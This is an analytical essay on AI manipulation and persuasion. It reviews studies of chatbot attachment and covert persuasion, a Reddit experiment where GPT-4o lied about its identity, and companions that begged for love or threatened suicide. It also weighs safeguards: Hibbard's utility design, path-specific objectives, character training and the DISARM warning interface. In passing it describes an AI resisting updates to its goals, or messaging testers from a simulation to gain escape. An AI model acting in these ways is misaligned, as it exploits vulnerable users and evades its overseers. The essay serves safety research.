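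Knowing the individual might still help an AI choose a victim. In the financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem switched to harmful options more often. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more seemed to do the same, but those results could be due to chance. An AI companion with access to years of conversation could easily work out which users had low self-esteem and make its bad offers only to them.

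### Making users love it

Hibbard also predicted that an AI would seek its users' love to gain influence. In a four-week study of about 2,000 adults, AISI tested the first part of this prediction, whether a chatbot can make people attached to it.

The method appears in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A *steering vector* is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. A multiplier, $\lambda$, sets how hard they push. The chatbot sought a relationship with the user when $\lambda$ was positive and avoided one when it was negative. The researchers could therefore vary the chatbot's friendliness and follow the effects over 20 daily sessions. Some participants talked to it about emotional matters and others about politics.

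Gausen, who works at AISI, reports that people became most attached to a chatbot that sought a relationship only moderately. This supports Hibbard's prediction, but it also suggests that an AI that wanted its users' love would increase its warmth only to the level that worked best, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' platform stops making its content more moreish just before users would leave.

A company could find that level without understanding anyone deeply, by trying several levels on different users and seeing which users came back. Knowing the individual would help more if the best level varied from person to person. One user may want a companion that asks about her day, while another may find the question intrusive and turn the companion off.

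The addiction-like pattern Gausen described also fits Hibbard's worry better than the simple explanation that people use a friendly chatbot because they enjoy it. A measure that counted only visits would not have shown the drop in enjoyment.

Psychologists disagree about how strong such bonds are. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with these machines, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide range of involvement. So "attachment" in a four-week trial may mean something much weaker than the love Hibbard had in mind.

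*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into longer conversations, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the study doesn't establish whether anyone designed the companions to behave this way or how well it worked. But these products make money when users stay, and their behavior closely matches what Hibbard expected.

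But this conduct is crude. Almost anyone would find it hard to walk away from someone who threatened suicide, so the threat requires no special knowledge of the user. If AISI's result about moderation applies to these products, the companions that begged were probably overdoing it, and a system that understood its users better would have been harder to recognise as manipulative.

The second part of Hibbard's prediction, that affection brings influence, is harder to judge from these studies. Gausen treats the ability to form relationships and the ability to persuade as separate, and an AI could be good at one without the other. Some indirect evidence suggests that a relationship makes persuasion easier. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and that text messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader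 knows, so AI might not be more persuasive than a trusted friend. But in Hibbard's scenario the AI is itself the trusted friend, and it has had years to learn what its user will believe.

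## Do the laboratory effects carry over to the world, and could they grow much larger?

In nearly every experiment on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to listen. Outside a study, people often ignore messages, distrust whoever sent them and forget most of what they read. An AI that strongly persuades people in a paid conversation might have little effect on those who are free to ignore it.

### Little trace in the midterms

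Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this has happened. Tadepalli accepts that the best models now out-argue the best human persuaders in a study, but finds almost no sign of such persuasion in elections or on social media.

The main example is the 2026 American midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had won voters over, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

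This is weak evidence. It counts against an enormous effect but not a modest one, because an election result has many causes, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a one-point gain in the other. An advertisement made with AI also can't answer a voter's objections, unlike the AI in the experiments.

AI text messages are a better test because voters can reply to them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that campaigns give a language model approved material and let it hold thousands of text conversations a day, sometimes to change voters' minds. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people targeted. These figures come from a single campaign and don't show whether anyone changed their mind, but they show that nearly everyone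 ignored the AI or stopped replying before it could make its case.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that the bots people see on Twitter are unconvincing, but people don't recognize a convincing bot as a bot.

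By contrast, at least one field experiment suggests that the effect can survive outside the laboratory, and may even grow there. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes how researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The model did better than about 98% of the forum's real users. When OpenAI had contractors rate similar arguments by the same model, it had reached only about the 78th percentile. On Reddit the model also lied freely, posing in one case as a rape victim and in another as a trauma counsellor. However, these readers had come to the forum looking for an argument, so the result may not hold in other settings.

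Some important kinds of influence would never show up in an election. For example, AISI mentions state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Each attempt needs to fool only one employer.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out other kinds of persuasion, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends, and offers no evidence about sales. We can therefore learn little from the midterms about a company like Omniscience, which deals with customers rather than voters.

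### The price of attention

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This supports the point about attention. An AI's words cost almost nothing, so if talking were the main expense, the saving would be far larger than a quarter to a half. Most of the money presumably goes on finding people who will listen.

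People may also object to hearing from an AI, and a voter who resents it can block the number. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies force people to see the AI's messages and don't measure whether they consider such outreach legitimate.

Hibbard's companion doesn't have these problems. Its users start the conversations and carry it around because they find it useful, and they may even like it. But they won't necessarily be interested in whatever the company wants to discuss, such as an argument about tax when they have asked for a pancake recipe.

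### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a familiar assistant can persuade its users. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and a voice mode, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states spent four weeks getting used to it.

For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest kept the ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the subject.

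The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21 points.

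Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had heard the assistant mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never heard about it.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assistant's side of the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

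$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

So the lack of openings halved the effect. Even among people who heard the argument, the assistant was only about a fifth as persuasive as the open conversation. It had less room to argue, and typically said 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The effects may also have faded. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert remark could be several weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14, compared with about 0.09 when the period was seven days. These people weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a separate test about social media, an effect of 0.17 fell to 0.10 after three weeks.

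Users of the covert version were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. An AI that followed Hibbard's equations would probably have decided that persuading them wasn't worth this loss, and avoided the subject.

### From basic income to dinner

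The experiment is the best evidence that a company can't easily turn a trusted assistant into a propagandist. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant designed to sell things, because users ask it about purchases all the time. Hibbard's companion orders people's food, so at every meal it has a chance to favour a restaurant that pays Omniscience a commission.

The trial in which a coding agent swayed professional analysts fits this explanation, because the analysts were already working on their decisions with the agent and its advice was always relevant. An AI seems to have far more influence over a question its user has brought to it than over one it has to slip into the conversation. But the choice of a method or a restaurant is also easier to influence than a political opinion, so the two experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from relevance.

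Velez and colleagues' chatbot was fairly limited in other ways. It was instructed to be restrained, talked with its users for only four weeks, and didn't learn which remarks had worked. The Omniscience AI would have years and could keep adjusting its approach. But Velez and colleagues also made persuasion easier by choosing a subject on which few people have firm views, paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and adding features that created openings for it. A company that wanted to change its users' minds about abortion would probably have even less effect.

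### How good could a persuader get?

Linch sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers:

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Median human | As good as an ordinary person |
| Median professional | As good as a typical salesperson at selling or a typical diplomat at negotiating |
| Peak human | As good as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy |
| Superhuman | Clearly better than the best people in several important respects |

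In October 2026, Linch rated current AI as between ordinary people and professionals at persuasion overall. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, December 2026) places it somewhere between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, but still between ordinary people and professionals in the world.

The lower placing rests largely on Linch's general impression that the laboratory results have made very little difference outside the laboratory. A more specific reason is that people in jobs that depend on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do. Programmers use them far more, as expected in a field where AI already does much of the work at a professional level.

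Linch counts almost any kind of directed influence as persuasion, including building relationships and starting movements, so a single rating of an AI's persuasiveness can hide large differences between skills. An AI can be very good at persuading people in a 15-minute typed argument but bad at winning over a suspicious colleague over a year. Linch also doubts that we can learn much about fundraising from the charity experiment, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations of less than a pound.

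To reach Linch's top tier, an AI would only have to be better at politics than Clinton and better at diplomacy than Zhou. That is far easier than reaching Bostrom's "superpower", which must exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and it doesn't require anything like hypnosis or a secret phrase that hijacks the brain. Both men were human, and there is no reason to think human evolution stopped exactly at the limit of these skills, so it is hard to see why nothing could be better.

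Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, suggests that an AI could use the easiest way to persuade people to do something, which is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried little formal power. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He got senators seats they preferred, and they owed him favours in return. It hardly mattered that many of them disliked and distrusted him.

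An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find many more trades than Johnson could. Binder concludes that AI could become at least as persuasive as honest methods allow, and that even this level may be superhuman.

This supports Hibbard's argument by making great influence more plausible, but weakens it by giving the AI less reason to manipulate anyone. In the subscription example, the companion stopped waiting for lonely evenings once it could make its plain offers attractive enough. A system that was superhumanly good at finding deals might rarely need to exploit a weakness. Binder still thinks the result could be dangerous, because customers could each gain from a deal but together give the AI more power than any of them wanted it to have.

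Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* gives a different reason to expect improvement. Some strategies may work very well, but only if every detail is right. An AI could find the right details over millions of conversations, while a human persuader never meets enough similar people to do so.

This is plausible, and it relies on the one thing the Omniscience AI certainly has. But it holds only if such strategies exist. If people differ too much, or if a trick stops working once it becomes common, the AI may learn little more from a million conversations than from a thousand.

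### Adults and children

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare superhuman persuasion, for people who find it hard to imagine, to an intelligent adult convincing a child to do things that are bad for the child. They suggest the advantage may come from greater knowledge, better reasoning, more skill at psychological manipulation, or a willingness to ignore ethical limits.

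The analogy captures the difference in knowledge. If an adult tells a four-year-old that the ice cream van plays music only when it has run out of ice cream, the child can't check. Hibbard's users are in much the same position when the companion tells them why it chose a particular insurance policy. The analogy also captures trust, because children believe their parents partly because their parents have often been right before. Bengio and colleagues expect that an AI might likewise earn someone's trust before manipulating them.

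But adults have other advantages over children. They are bigger, control the money, and decide where a child goes and whom the child meets. A child also has an immature brain and very little experience of being cheated. Users of an AI companion are adults who have dealt with salespeople. They can take time over a decision, ask a friend, complain to a regulator or consult a rival AI.

How much that protects them depends on whether their other sources are independent. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could also target a person's allies and the information that person sees. In Hibbard's story, the friend whose advice the user wants talks to the same central AI. This makes the users more like children than they would otherwise be, but mainly because one company supplies everybody, not because the AI is so intelligent.

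An intelligent adult can sometimes talk a child into something harmful, but can't reliably talk a child into any particular thing. A parent putting a three-year-old to bed knows far more than the child, reasons far better, and can predict every excuse, yet the child may still refuse. The parent often succeeds only by picking the child up, which an AI companion on a phone can't do.

Bengio and colleagues also compare possible new methods of manipulation to the Go moves AI found that even the best human players hadn't imagined. People's defences evolved against other people, so an unfamiliar method might get past them. But a Go program can practise by playing millions of games against itself, with the result of each available immediately. To learn what will influence people, an AI has to practise on real people, or on a model of them accurate enough to replace them.

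### Einstein's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that being far more intelligent than another creature doesn't guarantee control over it. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on his site Idle Words, he imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat's behaviour for years and still be unable to talk it into going in. Einstein was strong enough to try force, but his intelligence wouldn't help him then, and the cat might well win. Cegłowski added that Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to massacre emus in the 1930s, but the birds scattered and defeated them.

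MIRI replied that people are much easier to influence with words than cats are. People act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning, so someone who can only type can still persuade, hire or blackmail them. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay a person to put it there. Even a cat can sometimes be trained with rewards instead of forced, given enough time. As for the emus, MIRI argued that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, citing how people once fought rats with clubs and now use poison and birth control.

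The reply about language is convincing. Hawking struggled partly because he and the cat shared no language, which wouldn't be a problem for an AI that has read most of what people have written. Rats are still plentiful, so the reply about them is less comforting than it sounds.

Ernest Davis made a more careful version of the objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), where he doubted that more intelligence must bring more power. He pointed out that human ancestors' brains grew a great deal before our species appeared, yet for most of that time those ancestors gained no spectacular power over the world. He complained that Bostrom treats social skill as something that simply comes with intelligence, along with every other ability. Davis also thought that an AI that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people, so a master manipulator would have to understand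 morality well.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that an AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over people, just as people have one over chimpanzees without being able to do everything. MIRI also expects the gap between AI and people to be far larger than the one between an elephant and a mouse, which was Davis's comparison. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI adds that an AI could understand morality without adopting it, as successful confidence tricksters do.

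Speed is less of an advantage in a conversation. An AI can do a century's worth of thinking before it sends its next message, but it still has to wait for the user to read it, and it can learn how she reacts only as fast as she reacts. Talking to millions of people at once would help more, because the AI would see more reactions.

Sceptics can now make a better case than Davis or Cegłowski did, because they have measurements. People have always competed to influence each other, with wealth and power at stake, and even the most gifted persuaders fail most of the time. That suggests the limit lies in the listener. In the 2025 experiments with 19 models, AI shifted opinions by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and using ten times as much computation in training added only 1.59 points. At that rate, doubling the average shift would take about two million times as much computation.

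This is a serious argument, but the measurement covers one short conversation about politics between strangers. Training a small model specifically to persuade made it much more persuasive without making it larger. The trend also doesn't show what an AI could do over several years, or by choosing when to persuade someone. Davis and Cegłowski are right that intelligence alone doesn't confer power over people, but everyone also carries the Omniscience AI in their pocket.

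### A ceiling or a slow start

Suppose that in five years AI still has little visible influence on what people buy or believe. Perhaps people can't be moved much further than human persuaders already move them. Or perhaps AI could move them a long way but few organisations have learned to use it. The total effect would look the same in both cases, because it is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{share of people reached} \times \text{effect on each person reached}$$

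The effects in the world could be small because slow adoption limits how many people are affected, or because there is a ceiling on how much each person can be influenced. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat a field experiment like Velez and colleagues' with each new generation of models. Each experiment should use a decision that people already bring to their assistant, such as which phone contract to buy, and the same number of conversations. If the models kept improving at other tasks but influenced users no more than before, that would be good evidence of a ceiling. If each generation influenced users more, slow adoption would explain the small effects, and we should expect them to grow.

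Velez and colleagues' results can't show whether the effect levels off as people have more persuasive conversations. People whose habits offered more openings were no more persuaded, though the top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third had 0.78. But even if every conversation had worked equally well, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

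Sales figures would provide a second test. If AI sellers are much better than human ones, the first companies to use them should sell more to each customer, and their rivals should copy them quickly. If there is a ceiling on persuasion, those companies will save on wages but sell each customer about as much as before. Researchers would also have to count cancellations and refunds over the following year, since an AI companion that sold subscriptions to people on lonely evenings might make many sales in the first month that customers later cancelled.

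## Can a system with this knowledge be built not to manipulate?

The Omniscience AI exploits its users because its goal is profit. With a different goal, it could use the same knowledge to serve them, and Hibbard spends much of his book designing such a goal. His design replaced an earlier plan, which he abandoned after finding that it would reward an AI for tampering with people.

### Training on happiness

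In 2001, Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines should feel "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build that ability into more capable machines as a fixed source of reward, so that they would learn to do whatever made people happy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this plan as an example of how well-meaning engineers could destroy the world. He asked whether a machine trained on photographs of smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because they are easier to make than happy people.

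Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason" for imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Face recognition systems of the time could already pick out particular people in surveillance video.

Yudkowsky answered in a June 2006 email that telling two pictures apart is different from putting them in the right category. The machine would see the difference between a person and a smiley face, but it might still count both as smiles, because nobody had shown it a molecular smiley face during training and told it that this wasn't a smile.

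Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) illustrates the problem with a story that may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then classified 100 new photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

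Hibbard replied by email that people agree on most categories, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same ones. But he gave up the idea of fixing the machine's notion of happiness in advance, and said the machine should keep learning as people changed. He added that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

Hibbard's position on categories now looks more accurate. Today's AI models learn ordinary concepts from human writing and pictures, and can easily distinguish a smiley face from a happy person.

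Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if the machine's idea of a smile is exactly right. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky wrote, it will "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". One reader found the smiley faces a silly example and suggested a better one, in which the AI puts a drug in the water supply that makes everybody deeply content. In that example too, the AI is right that the people are content.

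Hibbard eventually accepted this objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify those people to be easier to satisfy. He credited the researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and called the smiley-face argument "moot".

### Who judges the future

The design in Hibbard's book still relies on what people value, but it changes whose opinion counts. The AI has to learn values by observing people, because people are bad at writing their values down. Hibbard mentions an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographs of women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had picked it.

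The design has two stages. In the first, each person talks to a separate assistant that knows nobody else, while another system watches all the conversations and learns a model of society. This system takes no action except to report its model. In the second, a system that can act uses the model to predict how each person would rate each possible future from 0 to 1. It uses simulated people because there are far too many futures for real people to rate.

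In simplified notation, the system's utility for a future $h'$ is

$$U(h') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f\big(u_d^{\text{now}}(h')\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of people alive now, $|D|$ is its size, and $u_d^{\text{now}}(h')$ is the rating that person $d$, as she is now, would give that future. The function $f$ gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

The word "now" is what deals with the drug. Suppose an AI can either improve people's housing and health care or drug the water. The ratings might look like this:

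| What the AI does | Rating by people living in that future | Rating by people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Improves housing and health care | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Drugs the water | 0.95 | 0.10 |

An AI that goes by the first column will drug the water, because drugged people are delighted with their lives. One that goes by the second will improve the housing. It knows that the drug would make people approve, but approval produced by the drug adds nothing to its utility. (Hibbard's own example is an AI that operates on a man's brain so that he will approve whether or not it helps him.)

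He closes two similar loopholes. Because $D$ contains only people who are alive now, the AI can't raise its utility by creating people who are easier to please. And because the dead count as 0, it gains nothing by killing people who are hard to please.

The function $f$ protects minorities. Suppose a trick would raise the ratings of 98 people from 0.70 to 0.71 but lower those of two gullible people from 0.50 to 0.10. The total rating would rise by 0.18, so an AI that maximised the average would use the trick. If $f$ is a square root, which has roughly the shape Hibbard wants, the total of the square roots would fall by about 0.20, so the AI would not use it. The AI would still exploit the gullible people if the majority were large enough or their loss mild enough.

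The design protects much less against slow manipulation. A simulated person judges a future by exploring a short stretch of it. Suppose an AI companion spends ten years drawing its user away from her friends. A judge who explored one evening of that future would see a woman enjoying a chat at home. To object, the judge would have to notice that her friends had stopped coming and that the companion was the reason.

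The ratings also contain people's mistakes. Hibbard expects averaging over many people to filter out individual inconsistencies, and it does filter out random errors. But if nearly everyone rates a friendly voice too highly, the average rating will also be too high. The AI would then use friendly voices more than people would want if they thought about it carefully.

A third difficulty is that values change. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today, and concludes that the AI must relearn people's values regularly. But an AI does worse by its current values if its goal later changes. Hibbard recognises that it might therefore try to prevent the updates, so he makes them part of its design instead of letting it choose whether they happen. If its model of the world includes these updates, it could still influence the next one by persuading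 people not to change their minds. It might have a reason to do this even though it was designed to have no reason to give people new values.

Hibbard would test the AI in a simulated society before releasing it. He worries that the AI might use the simulation to send its testers a message offering to work for them in the real world if they helped it. He therefore wants the simulation to finish before anybody looks at the results, so that the testers would see any such message too late to help the AI. He also wants the AI's goal to refer only to the simulated world, so that it gains nothing by getting out.

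### An intrusive remedy

The AI has to know everybody extremely well to predict how they would rate any possible future. Hibbard calls his own design "extremely intrusive". He also admits that it is manipulative, and says "the manipulation would be subtle" if people dislike overt manipulation.

People can rate a future lower only for what they can see in it, so the design gives the AI a reason to avoid obvious manipulation and much less reason to avoid the kind nobody notices. Hibbard defends the design by arguing that advanced AI will probably be intrusive and manipulative anyway, and that it is better for a system based on human values to do this than one based on profit. He acknowledges that others, such as the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Bill McKibben, think humanity should do without such AI altogether.

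He suggests two levels of opting out. At the first level, a person doesn't talk to an assistant, but the system still observes her and includes her values in its utility function, perhaps less accurately. At the second, the system observes her only incidentally, for example when she speaks to someone it is observing, and leaves her values out.

The second level gives her privacy, but if the AI harms her, its utility falls only if other people care about her. Hibbard says that their compassion would be her only protection. She also can't opt out of the AI's influence, because it will still advise her employer, her friends and the people she votes with. Elsewhere in the book, he describes the arrangement as a contract in which people agree to let the AI model them in return for having their values count. She is in a poor position to negotiate that contract, because refusing it would leave her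 dependent on other people's compassion.

Perhaps manipulation is acceptable if the people it affects would endorse it. Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated. They suggest that platforms could ask users how much time they would like to spend there next month, and ask them after a change whether they approve of it.

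Asking people only afterwards fails in the case of the drugged water, since everybody who drank it would approve. Asking only beforehand can fail too, because a man who has joined a cult may refuse to let anyone talk him out of it, and be grateful a year later that somebody did. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answer, and that it would be unethical to act on some people's wishes about how they want to change.

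Asking beforehand is still the better safeguard against a powerful AI, provided the user knows what methods it will use and can change her mind. If a smoker tells his AI companion to make him feel guilty whenever he is about to buy cigarettes, he has little to complain about when it does. But Hibbard's AI would use its model of him to predict that he would approve, and go ahead without asking. Even if the prediction is correct, he hasn't agreed to anything, and he has had no chance to say that he would rather keep smoking than have a machine make him feel guilty.

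### Ignoring what influence would gain

Engineers could try to build an AI that gains nothing by changing people, which is a more modest goal than building one that knows and serves everybody's values. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Engineers can remove the incentive to influence people, either by limiting the system's actions so that it can't affect them or by heavily penalising influence. Or they can hide the incentive by having the system choose its actions as if they had no effect on certain parts of a person's mind.

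Removing the incentive is hard because most useful systems have to influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that picks mathematics exercises for students, which would be useless if it couldn't change what they believe. Penalizing only harmful influence would avoid this problem, but someone would have to define which influence is harmful.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general method for hiding it. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what a good state of it would be, and easy for deliberate action to do harm there. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their system maximises only the part of its reward that doesn't come about through its effect on anything delicate. It picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value of

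$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z$ is the delicate part of the world and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state it would have been in if the system had taken some default action $\bar a$ instead.

In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With the new objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. Pushing them therefore doesn't increase the calculated reward, and the robot goes the long way.

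The same method would stop the recommender that made its user angry to get more clicks. Angry posts got more clicks only after they had changed her mood. If the recommender had to predict clicks as if she would stay calm, it would always predict fewer for angry posts than for balanced ones, so it would not start showing them.

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare the kind of mind their method suits to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but withstands any amount of clumsy handling. They think political beliefs may be fairly robust in this way. Other things may be easier to change by accident. If the posts a user finds most interesting also radicalise her, a system that is only trying to interest her will still radicalise her.

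This problem appeared in a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed the users somewhat.

Hibbard's design handles this kind of accident better. His AI also uses people's current values. Farquhar and colleagues treat a similar proposal, freezing a model of a user's preferences, as a special case of their method. But people today would give a low rating to a future in which they had become extremists, so Hibbard's AI has an incentive to avoid that outcome even as a side effect, while the recommender would have no incentive either way.

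A worse problem for the Omniscience scenario is that people already have many weaknesses the system could exploit. If the person in the ice cream example falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage because the robot can adapt to events it didn't deliberately cause. A companion built on the same principle would never make its customer lonely, but it would still wait for an evening when she was lonely anyway to offer the subscription, because the well-timed offer would be worth more than the plain one.

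Designers also have to choose the default. Carroll and colleagues ask what it means for a recommender to be absent. The user might see random posts, use a competitor or stay off such platforms, and in some of these cases her views might become more extreme anyway. Farquhar and colleagues write that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

When an interaction lasts more than one step, experiments alone can't establish how much of a reward came through the user's state of mind, so the method generally needs a simulation or further assumptions. An AI that understood people completely could simulate them very well, so in this respect its knowledge would make the safeguard easier to build.

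### Training a model's character

AI developers currently rely mostly on training their models to behave well. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and which the company uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases. Appeals to emotion are allowed if they are accurate and relevant. Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This is much like Breakey's sunlight test, except that the model has to apply it to itself.

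A rule against exploiting users' weaknesses could protect someone who is lonely one evening, even if the system didn't cause the loneliness. Path-specific objectives don't cover that case. But the model has to follow the rule in situations its developers never thought of.

Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some training carries over to situations unlike those in the training data. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. When the models were tested on fictional dilemmas that they faced themselves, their misbehaviour fell almost to zero. Training on examples similar to the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. So explaining the reasons for good behaviour may work better than training a model on particular cases.

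Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. In its *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, since some kinds of training can carry over well even if most don't. But a companion that talks to everyone needs a very reliable character. If it had one conversation a day with each of a billion people and behaved well in 99.9% of them, it would behave badly a million times a day. Those failures could be concentrated among unusual users, whose conversations least resemble the training examples.

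### Warning the user

If nobody can be sure that an AI won't manipulate people, another program could warn them when the AI tries to. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this with 488 people, who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. It could choose from 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

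About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and small tags then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked on a reply could see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, designed like a nutrition label.

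All participants rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after talking to the chatbot. The ratings of those who used DISARM moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim. These participants also thought its advice was more biased, and rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable.

This is a large effect, but DISARM relied on information that no real user would have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it was about to use, and the interface read this plan. Smith and colleagues had also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two researchers who labelled the same 100 replies scored between 0.35 and 0.49. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. The DISARM result shows that people can resist manipulation when a tool reliably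 points it out, but nobody yet knows how to build a tool that can do this without seeing the chatbot's plan.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the tags and explanations mattered. The opening notice might have worked nearly as well by itself, since it was an explicit warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment didn't test whether such an interface would make people distrust an honest one.

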